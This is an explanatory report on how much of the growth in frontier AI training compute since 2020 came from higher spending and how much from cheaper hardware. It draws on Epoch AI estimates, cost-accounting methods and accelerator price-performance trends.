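# Hardware Cost Decline and Competitive Spending as Limits on Frontier Training Compute Since 2020

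## What a frontier training run costs and what could limit its growth

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which larger models have billions. A training run sets these parameters. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to estimates in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Such growth requires better chips, more spending on chips, or both, and it also depends on chip production and electricity supply.

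A frontier model is one of the largest models by training compute at the time of its release. Researchers choose different cutoffs. Epoch AI's fivefold figure follows the top five models, while *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the top ten. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Developers also spend compute on experiments and failed runs, but the usual measure, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, covers only the final version of the system.

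### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measure an amount of work, but people often confuse them with FLOP per second, which measure speed, because engineers write the two almost alike.

For a language model the count is simple. Each token that passes through the model meets every parameter once, at a cost of one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token, the rule in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

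training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the model, uses these figures to calculate that training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation leaves out the attention operation, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

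This method needs the model's size, and OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4, as Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported. Outsiders can then work from the hardware instead, with a formula that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30 per cent, the training compute comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Such estimates are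 loose, since assuming 50 per cent instead would raise this one by two thirds.

The V100 is an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units, or GPUs, while Google makes TPUs and Amazon makes Trainium chips. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. A chip that does thousands at once therefore finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does only a few. Nvidia's later H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, about eight times the V100's, so it can do at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026). Analysts measure the total computing power of a mix of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same power.

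No single chip available in 2020 could have trained GPT-3. Its parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest GPU memory that Li cites in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* was 48 gigabytes. OpenAI therefore split the model across many V100s, using part of a Microsoft cluster with fast links between the chips.

### Why laboratories want larger runs

Laboratories pay for larger runs because the results improve predictably with size. Kaplan and colleagues trained models over a wide range of sizes and measured the loss, a number that shrinks as predictions get better. They found power laws, in which multiplying the parameters, the data or the compute by a fixed factor reduces the loss by a fixed fraction, provided the other two do not limit it. Doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5 per cent, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times more parameters,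 according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). On Kaplan and colleagues' fit for compute, where the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. The laws were so influential because they were regular. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw at most a slight departure from it, so a developer can study small models and predict roughly what a very expensive one will achieve. Later researchers concluded that data should grow in step with parameters, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any extra compute into larger models. The laws do not guarantee a return on the money. They concern technical measures and not value to users, and OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its improvements were consistent with them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

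### What GPT-3 cost, and what a dollar bought

Brown and colleagues state no cost for GPT-3. The familiar figure of over $4.6 million is an estimate by Li for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li assumed that a V100 GPU performs 28 trillion floating-point operations per second, calculated that one chip would need 355 years to train the model, and multiplied that time by Lambda's rental price of $1.50 an hour. The result is roughly what an outside customer would have paid to rent the chips for a single training run. The amount OpenAI paid is not public.

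The estimate depends considerably on the assumed speed. At 30 per cent of Epoch AI's peak figure for the V100, each chip delivers 37.5 trillion FLOP per second, which reduces the chip time to about 265 years and the cost to $3.5 million. The order of magnitude therefore seems reliable, but the second digit is not very reliable.

Whatever the true bill was, one identity holds by definition:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP obtained per dollar

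On Li's assumptions a dollar bought about 6.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and $4.6 million bought about 3.1 × 10²³.

When spending and FLOP per dollar both grow, their growth factors multiply. For example, with invented numbers, if a laboratory spends four times as much on a run as it did the year before and each dollar buys twice as many FLOP, compute grows eightfold. Adding the percentage increases, 300 and 100, would wrongly suggest fivefold growth. Logarithms can divide the growth between the two factors because they turn multiplication into addition. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings. Here spending doubled twice and FLOP per dollar doubled once, so compute doubled three times. Spending therefore accounts for two thirds of the growth and FLOP per dollar for one third. Any other base gives the same shares.

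This logarithmic breakdown is only bookkeeping and does not establish causes. Cheaper computing may lead a laboratory to spend more, in which case part of the growth attributed to spending was caused by the hardware. FLOP per dollar is also broader than price-performance, the usual measure of hardware progress, which is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of chip price. Raising utilization from 30 to 40 per cent yields a third more FLOP per dollar but leaves price-performance unchanged. Both measures fall if a chip maker raises the price of an unchanged chip.

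### Purchase cost and amortized cost

The cost of a training run can be reported as purchase cost or amortized cost, and the two can differ widely. Purchase cost is the price of buying the chips, servers and the network that connects them outright. Amortized cost is the share of that price assigned to one run, based on how long the run used the chips. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate a purchase cost of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million, including electricity. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure.

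The gap is so wide because a training run uses up only a small part of the hardware's value, and the owner keeps the rest for later work. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips arrive. Equipment that cost $100 new is then worth $72 after a year, and a run that occupies it for the next three months uses up about $6 of the $72.

Amortized cost is useful for judging whether training and running models is profitable over time. Purchase cost is the better guide to who can enter the business, because the laboratory or a cloud company that rents to it must have the $800 million before the run can start. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a broader term for what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. It includes the buildings, which Cottier and colleagues leave out of their estimates.

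The identity works with either amortized cost or purchase cost, as long as every figure uses the same one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar of amortized cost but only 2.5 × 10¹⁶ per dollar of purchase cost. The purchase figure is less than half of what Li's rental dollar bought for GPT-3. That gap comes from comparing purchase cost with rental cost, not from computing becoming more expensive between the two models.

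Cottier and colleagues find that costs calculated at public cloud prices are about twice as high as amortized costs on average, since most frontier developers own their hardware or rent it on private terms. Estimates also depend on whether they cover only the final training run or the model's whole development. For the whole development, including experiments but not staff, Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost at about $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. Meyer reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of "more than" $100 million for GPT-4. If he meant the whole project, his figure and the $40 million estimate can both be right.

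### What "sets the pace" can mean

The question of whether hardware or money sets the pace of training compute may be about which of them contributed more to past growth, which can be calculated with logarithms once the data are in. It may also be about the binding constraint today, meaning the only limit whose loosening would raise training compute at once. Or it may be about which factor will govern growth in the years ahead.

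The main cause of past growth in compute can differ from what limits growth now. In a hypothetical industry, compute grew mainly because companies spent more every year. Their orders now fill every chip factory, so factory output is the limit, and another billion dollars would only raise the price of chips that would have been made anyway. If the factories later expand but annual spending reaches the most that companies can fund from income and borrowing, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve.

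The binding constraint also depends on whether one laboratory or all of them have more to spend. A single laboratory with an extra billion dollars can outbid its rivals for chips and enlarge its next run, so money is its limit. If every laboratory had an extra billion and chip output stayed fixed, they would bid against each other for the same chips. How much more compute they could buy together depends on supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one per cent. The higher the elasticity, the more of the extra money goes to additional chips rather than higher prices.

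Four main factors could set the limit. Hardware improvement raises the FLOP that each dollar buys. Capital can come from a laboratory's own revenue, from investors and lenders, or from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud services and data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Lenders may ask for a backstop, a promise by a stronger company to cover part of their losses if the borrower or tenant stops paying.

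Physical supply stands between the money and working chips. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside the processor and comes from three main producers. It needs advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processor and memory into one module. Then it needs a building and electricity. In 2024 Epoch AI named chip production and power among the obstacles that might slow the growth of compute, together with willingness to invest and a scarcity of training data. (Scarce data would limit what a laboratory can usefully do with compute, which is a different thing from limiting how much it can get.)

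The remaining candidate is how a laboratory allocates its chips. A laboratory can use the same chips for a final training run, experiments, or serving customers, and the identity includes only the dollars spent on the run. It can therefore enlarge its next model without buying more chips by taking capacity from its other work, but only until the run uses all of its capacity.

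## How much of the growth came from spending and how much from hardware

Epoch AI estimates on its November 2026 dashboard that, since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown 5× a year and the cost of training them 3.5× a year. FLOP per dollar therefore grew a little over 1.4× a year (5 ÷ 3.5). In doublings per year, these rates are 2.32 for compute, 1.81 for spending and 0.51 for FLOP per dollar, so spending accounts for about 78 per cent of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for about 22 per cent.

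Epoch AI estimates that compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At these rates, compounded over the same period, spending on a single run rose about 1,300-fold, while FLOP per dollar rose less than eightfold.

The 1.4 comes from division rather than direct measurement, so it includes better chips, higher utilization and the errors in both trends. It agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's separate series for chip performance per dollar, which has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Spending's 78 per cent share is uncertain because the growth rates behind it are. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4× to 6× for compute growth. If costs grew 3.5× a year, spending's share would be 90 per cent with compute growth of 4× and 70 per cent with 6×. Slower cost growth would also lower the share, to 68 per cent if costs grew 3× a year and compute 5×. Spending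 accounts for most of the growth in all of these cases, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for notable AI models of every kind since 2010.

### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

A laboratory can perform more operations in a training run by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured how much each factor contributed to growth in training compute for 63 models released from 2018 onwards, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. The researchers excluded fine-tuned models, which are made by training an existing model a little further. They fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each factor, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamplings of the models to see how much the rates varied.

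| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |

The shares again come from logarithms, and they add up to 101% because of rounding. Multiplying the three rates gives about 3.6× a year, whereas compute for these models grew 4.17×. The two results differ because each rate is based on a somewhat different set of models. Some developers, for example, name the chip without saying how many they used or for how long. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, close to the direct estimate of 4.17×.

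Utilization might be a fourth factor. It rose about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7 per cent of the growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small. The choice of models matters more, since the share due to the number of chips rose from a median of 40 per cent to 48 per cent when the researchers kept only the five largest models at each date.

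A laboratory pays for every chip-hour it uses, either as rent or as depreciation on hardware it owns. The number of chips grew by 1.69× a year and the length of training runs by 1.53×, so chip-hours, the product of the two, grew by about 2.6× a year. At a constant price per chip-hour, spending would have grown at the same rate, which is 73 per cent of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

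Longer training runs raise amortized cost without raising purchase cost. If a laboratory that owns 10,000 chips trains for six months instead of three, it buys no new hardware, but the run uses up about twice as much of the hardware's value and keeps the chips from other work for three more months. A laboratory short of capital can therefore lengthen its runs for a while, although beyond some length a run is no longer worthwhile.

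New generations of chips usually cost more per unit, so part of the gain in speed also comes from spending. In the price list that Cottier and colleagues compiled, Nvidia's V100 sold for $11,458 in 2018 and its successor, the A100, for $15,000 in 2020. The A100 was 2.5 times as fast for 1.3 times the price, so on a logarithmic scale the higher price accounts for about 30 per cent of the extra speed. If that pair were typical, about 8 of the 27 percentage points for chip speed would belong to spending, raising its share to about 81 per cent, close to the 78 per cent from the dollar figures. The agreement is partly luck, because the two calculations cover different years and models.

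Chips also run faster when each number takes up 16 bits of memory rather than 32, at some loss of precision. Epoch AI counted each chip at its speed in the format the developer used, or most likely used, so some of the growth in chip speed came from programmers learning to train with less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a sense of the size of this effect in a separate breakdown of electricity use. Over ten years, lower-precision formats reduced the power needed for a given amount of compute eightfold, and more efficient hardware reduced it twelvefold.

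### The cost series from 2016

The 3.5× figure for costs is recent, and an older one still circulates. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. They used 45 models and counted amortized hardware and electricity costs for the final training run. In a later revision of the full paper, Cottier and colleagues kept 41 models, the last from December 2023, and found the same rate with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0× to 2.9×.

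They started from what the chips cost to buy. Where they had the price of a single chip, they added about 64 per cent for the rest of the server and then another 23 per cent for the network between servers. After depreciating this price to the start of the run, they charged the run for the part of the remaining value that it used up:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

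The bracket converts chip-hours into chip-years by dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value. It is slightly higher than the 28 per cent annual loss under the paper's assumptions because the formula approximates a curved decline with a straight line. The difference is negligible for runs of a few months. In an invented example, a run of 10 million chip-hours on hardware worth $20,000 per chip would cost about $7.4 million, or 74 cents per chip-hour, before electricity.

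Google's models were a problem for this method because Google does not sell its TPUs, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to manufacture and what a GPU of the same speed would sell for, and took the geometric mean of the two. For the TPU v4 these figures were far apart, at about $2,200 and $12,100. When they dropped the models that relied on these estimated prices, the growth rate rose to 3.0× a year and the remaining 22 models lay closer to the trend.

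As a check, they priced the same chip-hours at what cloud companies charged to rent the chips. Costs calculated this way grew 2.6× a year in the first version of the study and 2.5× in the revision. This supports their assumptions about prices and depreciation, but it doesn't test the chip-hours, because both methods use the same ones.

On average, chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent. Estimates of the whole development cost, including experiments and staff, are available for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of that total, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, counting equity as pay, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The decomposition into spending and hardware leaves out staff because salaries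 do not buy FLOP.

Few developers have published enough to show whether such estimates are right. Meta's engineers recorded in their logbook that OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million at cloud prices and $700,000 by the amortized method. For models trained on GPUs, they consider an amortized estimate accurate only within a factor of three or four. This uncertainty matters less for the growth rate than for any single model, because the rate would be the same if every estimate were half the true figure.

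### Why the newer figure is higher

Spending looks less dominant under the older cost trend of 2.4× a year. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, found that compute for the ten largest models across all fields had grown 4.2× a year since 2018. Spending growth of 2.4× would account for 61 per cent of that on a log scale, and FLOP per dollar would have risen 1.75× a year. The difference between the 2.4× and 3.5× figures therefore needs explaining.

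The start year probably explains a good part of the slower growth. In the late 2010s, some of the most expensive runs were for systems that played games. Epoch AI's list of training costs puts OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, at $4 million in December 2019. GPT-3 cost an estimated $2 million five months later. A trend that begins in 2016 and includes such systems starts higher, so it rises more slowly.

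The choice of models has the same effect. Epoch AI's compute figure on the dashboard tracks the five largest language models, and language models were cheap to train before GPT-3. T5-11B, one of the largest of 2019, cost about $80,000 on the same list. Cottier and colleagues used the ten largest models from every field, many of them trained on Google's TPUs. Their result without TPUs, 3.0×, closes more than half of the gap to 3.5×.

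Newer models could also have raised the rate, since Cottier and colleagues' data stop in 2023, but there is little evidence that they did. Epoch AI's cost list runs to July 2025, and the growth rate given with it is still 2.4× a year. However, the list contains only one model from 2025.

The compute trend is just as sensitive to these choices. A single rate fitted to 2017–2024 shows training compute for the ten largest language models growing about 10× a year, because language models started small and caught up with the rest of the field. From mid-2020 the rate was 5.0× a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. For the ten largest models of any kind, including two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, lowers the annual rate since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3×. A spending share is only meaningful if compute and cost cover the same models over the same years. The dashboard's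 pair of figures is the better match for the period since GPT-3, and the older pair is best read as a lower estimate from a different period.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Two models provide a simple test of these rates. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates or are calculated from them, with costs amortized and in 2023 dollars.

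| | GPT-3 | Grok 4 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 28 May 2020 | 9 July 2025 | 5.1 years | |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,600-fold | 4.2× |
| Cost of the run | $2 million | $500 million | 250-fold | 2.9× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6.5-fold | 1.4× |

Spending accounts for 75 per cent of the growth between these two models, and FLOP per dollar grew at almost the same rate as on the dashboard.

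Compute grew more slowly than 5× a year here because GPT-3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. By Epoch AI's figures, it used about 15 times as much as the fifth-largest language model of the time. Growth was about 4.6× a year if we compare the fifth-largest model at each date instead of the largest.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4's training run in two ways, and both gave $490 million. The first multiplied an estimated 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour. The second added the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both methods depend on the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred largely from public statements by xAI that it describes as often vague.

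The chip-hours provide another check on the run's total compute. At an H100's peak speed, 246 million chip-hours supply at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies 57 per cent utilization, somewhat above the usual 30 to 50 per cent. xAI may have done part of the work in a lower-precision format, in which the chip is faster. If not, and utilization was 40 per cent, the run would have used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

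Outside estimates differ by more than that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers think xAI may have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim the article calls dubious, while others put xAI's largest run nearer to 10²⁶. Growth since GPT-3 would be 4.9× a year under the first estimate and 3.1× under the second.

Spending's share of the growth also depends on whether the chips are owned or rented. Li estimated that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train at rental prices. The increase from that to Grok 4's $490 million is 107-fold, or 2.5× a year before inflation, which lowers spending's share to 63 per cent. The share drops because renting the chips for GPT-3 cost more than twice the amortized estimate, whereas the two costs were equal for Grok 4. A customer who always rented would have seen the price of a FLOP fall faster than a laboratory that owned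 its hardware, and would have needed a smaller budget increase. The two GPT-3 estimates also assume different chip speeds, so the rental market doesn't explain the whole gap between them.

### Causes, margins and missing data

Hardware may have caused more or less of the growth than its 22 per cent share in the accounts. Suppose that laboratories buy about 2 per cent more FLOP whenever the price of a FLOP falls by 1 per cent. A 1.43-fold gain in FLOP per dollar would then lead them to buy about twice as much compute (1.43²) and spend 1.43 times as much. The accounts would record half of this growth as better hardware and half as higher spending, although better hardware caused all of it. On the dashboard's figures, hardware would have caused 44 per cent of the growth in compute instead of 22.

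The opposite case is a laboratory that wants a training run of a certain size whatever it costs, perhaps because a rival has announced one. Cheaper chips then only save the laboratory money, and falling hardware prices cause none of the growth. The same growth rates are compatible with both cases. Distinguishing them requires knowing how laboratories' budgets respond to chip prices, which is a question about the chip market and the supply of capital.

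Chip prices also make it harder to separate spending from hardware progress because they include the seller's margin. Rising margins lead to overestimates of spending's contribution and underestimates of hardware progress, and falling margins do the reverse.

Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice the compute of GPT-4 and cost $30 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4, so Google got about three times as many FLOP per dollar. Google pays no Nvidia margin on its own TPUs, but it is hard to say how much of the gap this explains because the TPU costs are rough guesses.

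A less visible weakness is that cost and compute are often not independent estimates. Where it has only a FLOP figure, Epoch AI converts it into dollars in some of its work with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Dividing FLOP by this cost cancels out the FLOP and leaves peak speed × utilization × 3,600 ÷ price per GPU-hour. The researchers chose all of these inputs. For an H100 at 40 per cent utilization and $2 an hour, this gives 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, whatever the size of the model. The ratio therefore cannot be used to measure how much compute a developer actually got for its money.

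Some compute estimates are themselves derived from cost. Epoch AI estimated that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on comments suggesting that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Using that estimate to calculate how much compute a dollar buys would be circular.

Even where the evidence is better, cost estimates span a wide range. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI knew more about the cluster than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the lowest values gives a cost of about $130 million, and combining the highest gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost probably lies well inside that range, since all three guesses are unlikely to err in the same direction, but an error of a factor of two either way would not be surprising.

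In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI grades its records as "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). Its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which would make that model one of the largest of 2025, is "Speculative".

The problem is worse for 2026, because there are no public estimates for the largest closed models. Epoch AI's list of training compute ends in September 2025 with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used about 3 per cent as much compute as Grok 4. Outsiders can't fill the gap by assuming that each new model used more compute than the last, because GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Epoch AI analysis reported by Transformer. Epoch AI's counts of large models also include only those whose compute it can estimate, so they may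 omit models from a laboratory that discloses nothing.

The missing models could change the growth rate considerably. If nobody had trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 by November 2026, the compute of the largest run would have grown only 3.1× a year since GPT-3. If it had instead kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, or 4.4× a year since GPT-3.

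## How fast accelerators improve per dollar

Estimates of how much more computing a dollar buys each year range from about 30 to 50 per cent. They vary because chip prices are less public than chip speeds, and because every chip has several speeds, depending on the kind of arithmetic it does. Outsiders still know much more about accelerators than about the models trained on them, since Nvidia and its competitors publish the speed of the chips they sell.

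### Where the gains come from

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations per second, and the H100 of 2022 can do about 4,000 trillion in its fastest mode. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, split this thousandfold gain into factors in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a keynote at the Hot Chips conference. Later Nvidia slides on the National Academies website extend the list to the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100.

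| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip area | | 2× |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 4,800× |

These gains are in peak speed per chip, not per dollar, and low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones.

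Smaller transistors contribute surprisingly little here, although manufacturers went from a 28-nanometre process to a 4-nanometre one. This is partly because some of the gain listed under matrix instructions also depended on better manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, or grew about elevenfold in ten years, and Nvidia built its matrix units out of the extra transistors.

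An ordinary instruction starts one multiplication and one addition, and reading and decoding it can take more energy than the arithmetic. A matrix instruction multiplies two small grids of numbers, which spreads that overhead over dozens or hundreds of operations. Nvidia introduced circuits for these instructions, called tensor cores, with the V100 in 2017. According to TechPowerUp (2023), Dally said that such instructions made GPUs as efficient as single-purpose chips while keeping them programmable.

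Number formats differ in how many bits (binary digits) they use per number. FP32 uses 32, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 and INT8 use 8, and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but language models still work well with a good deal of rounding. Multiplying shorter numbers also takes much smaller circuits. In long multiplication by hand, two four-digit numbers need sixteen single-digit products while two two-digit numbers need only four, and multiplier circuits shrink similarly. Shorter numbers also take less time to move in and out of memory. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

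Epoch AI found that, across many chips, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic was about 13 times as fast. Both speedups combine the effects of shorter numbers and of tensor cores, which are units built for matrix arithmetic. Shorter numbers and tensor cores together account for about half of the improvement in chip speed since they were introduced.

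Sparsity only helps if the developer has set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. The H100 can perform 4,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity and about 2,000 trillion without it. For its newest chips, NVIDIA quotes training speeds without sparsity.

### Which gains are one-off

Chips have nearly exhausted the gains from shorter number formats. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Matrix instructions also look like a one-time gain, since Nvidia credits them with the same factor of 12.5 for the B200 as for the H100. Nvidia attributes the B200's speedup over the H100 to support for 4-bit numbers (2×), twice the chip area (2×) and slightly better transistors (1.2×).

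Adding silicon area increases speed per chip more than speed per dollar. Lithography machines cannot print a single piece of silicon, or die, larger than 858 square millimetres, so Nvidia joins two dies in each Blackwell package. Designers can add more dies, but each one raises the package's manufacturing cost.

The same comparison at constant precision shows a much smaller gain per unit of area. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. It has twice the area, so speed per unit of area rose only about 25 per cent in a generation. Better transistors can continue to provide such gains, but these are much smaller than the gains that made chips a thousand times faster.

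### The series since 2023

The 49 per cent on Epoch AI's dashboard comes from a series that tracks what buyers actually bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total spending on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The calculations cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Speed is measured in bit-operations per second, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. Doubling a chip's operations per second by halving its precision therefore doesn't count as an improvement. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars and cover the accelerator alone. Each chip has a single price for all years, except the H100 and the closely related H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

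The average is weighted by spending, so chips with poor performance per dollar count in proportion to what buyers spend on them. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

The result rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, so performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The growth was far from steady, as these figures calculated from the chip data show:

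| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year. Buyers were spending seven times as much per quarter as at the start of the period, but most of the money went to the same H100 line. Then Blackwell chips took over, and chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

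The fitted rate of 49 per cent a year is sensitive to the method because the series is short and jumps near the end. Growth calculated from the first and last quarters alone is 40 per cent a year. The fitted line is steeper because the early quarters are flat and the late ones high. Data from another generation or two of accelerators would show whether 49 per cent is the trend or mostly the result of one good product cycle.

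Epoch AI compares the GB300, Nvidia's most advanced chip of 2025, with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, or close to 50 per cent a year. Part of this was a one-off gain from the introduction of tensor cores, which the P100 lacked.

The 200-fold figure also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. The P100 could do 9.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, or 3.0 × 10¹⁴ bit-operations, and 200 times that is about 6 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI lists the GPU in the GB300 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations, the same as for the GB200. The remaining third of the 6 × 10¹⁶ must come from a shorter format, in which Nvidia raised the speed by half, and this does not help developers who train in 16 bits. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers the result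 of the same fit to the same twelve quarters from 49 to about 40 per cent a year.

### Why older estimates are lower

Older estimates of growth in performance per dollar mostly lie between 30 and 40 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from 2022, covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 33 per cent a year. It rose 40 per cent a year for the 26 models that researchers used for machine learning, and 26 per cent a year for the best-value GPU in each month. The 2023 report on machine learning hardware found growth of 39 per cent a year for AI chips, with an interval from 27 to 54 per cent.

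All of these studies count each chip model once, at its release price, regardless of how many units it sold. The 2026 series instead depends on what buyers purchase, so it can stay flat until better chips reach volume production and rise faster than chips improve when many buyers switch at once. The 2022 study had a mild version of this problem. Its researchers suspected that GPUs for machine learning appeared to improve faster partly because laboratories had moved to better models within the range, and they considered the slower rate for all GPUs more reliable.

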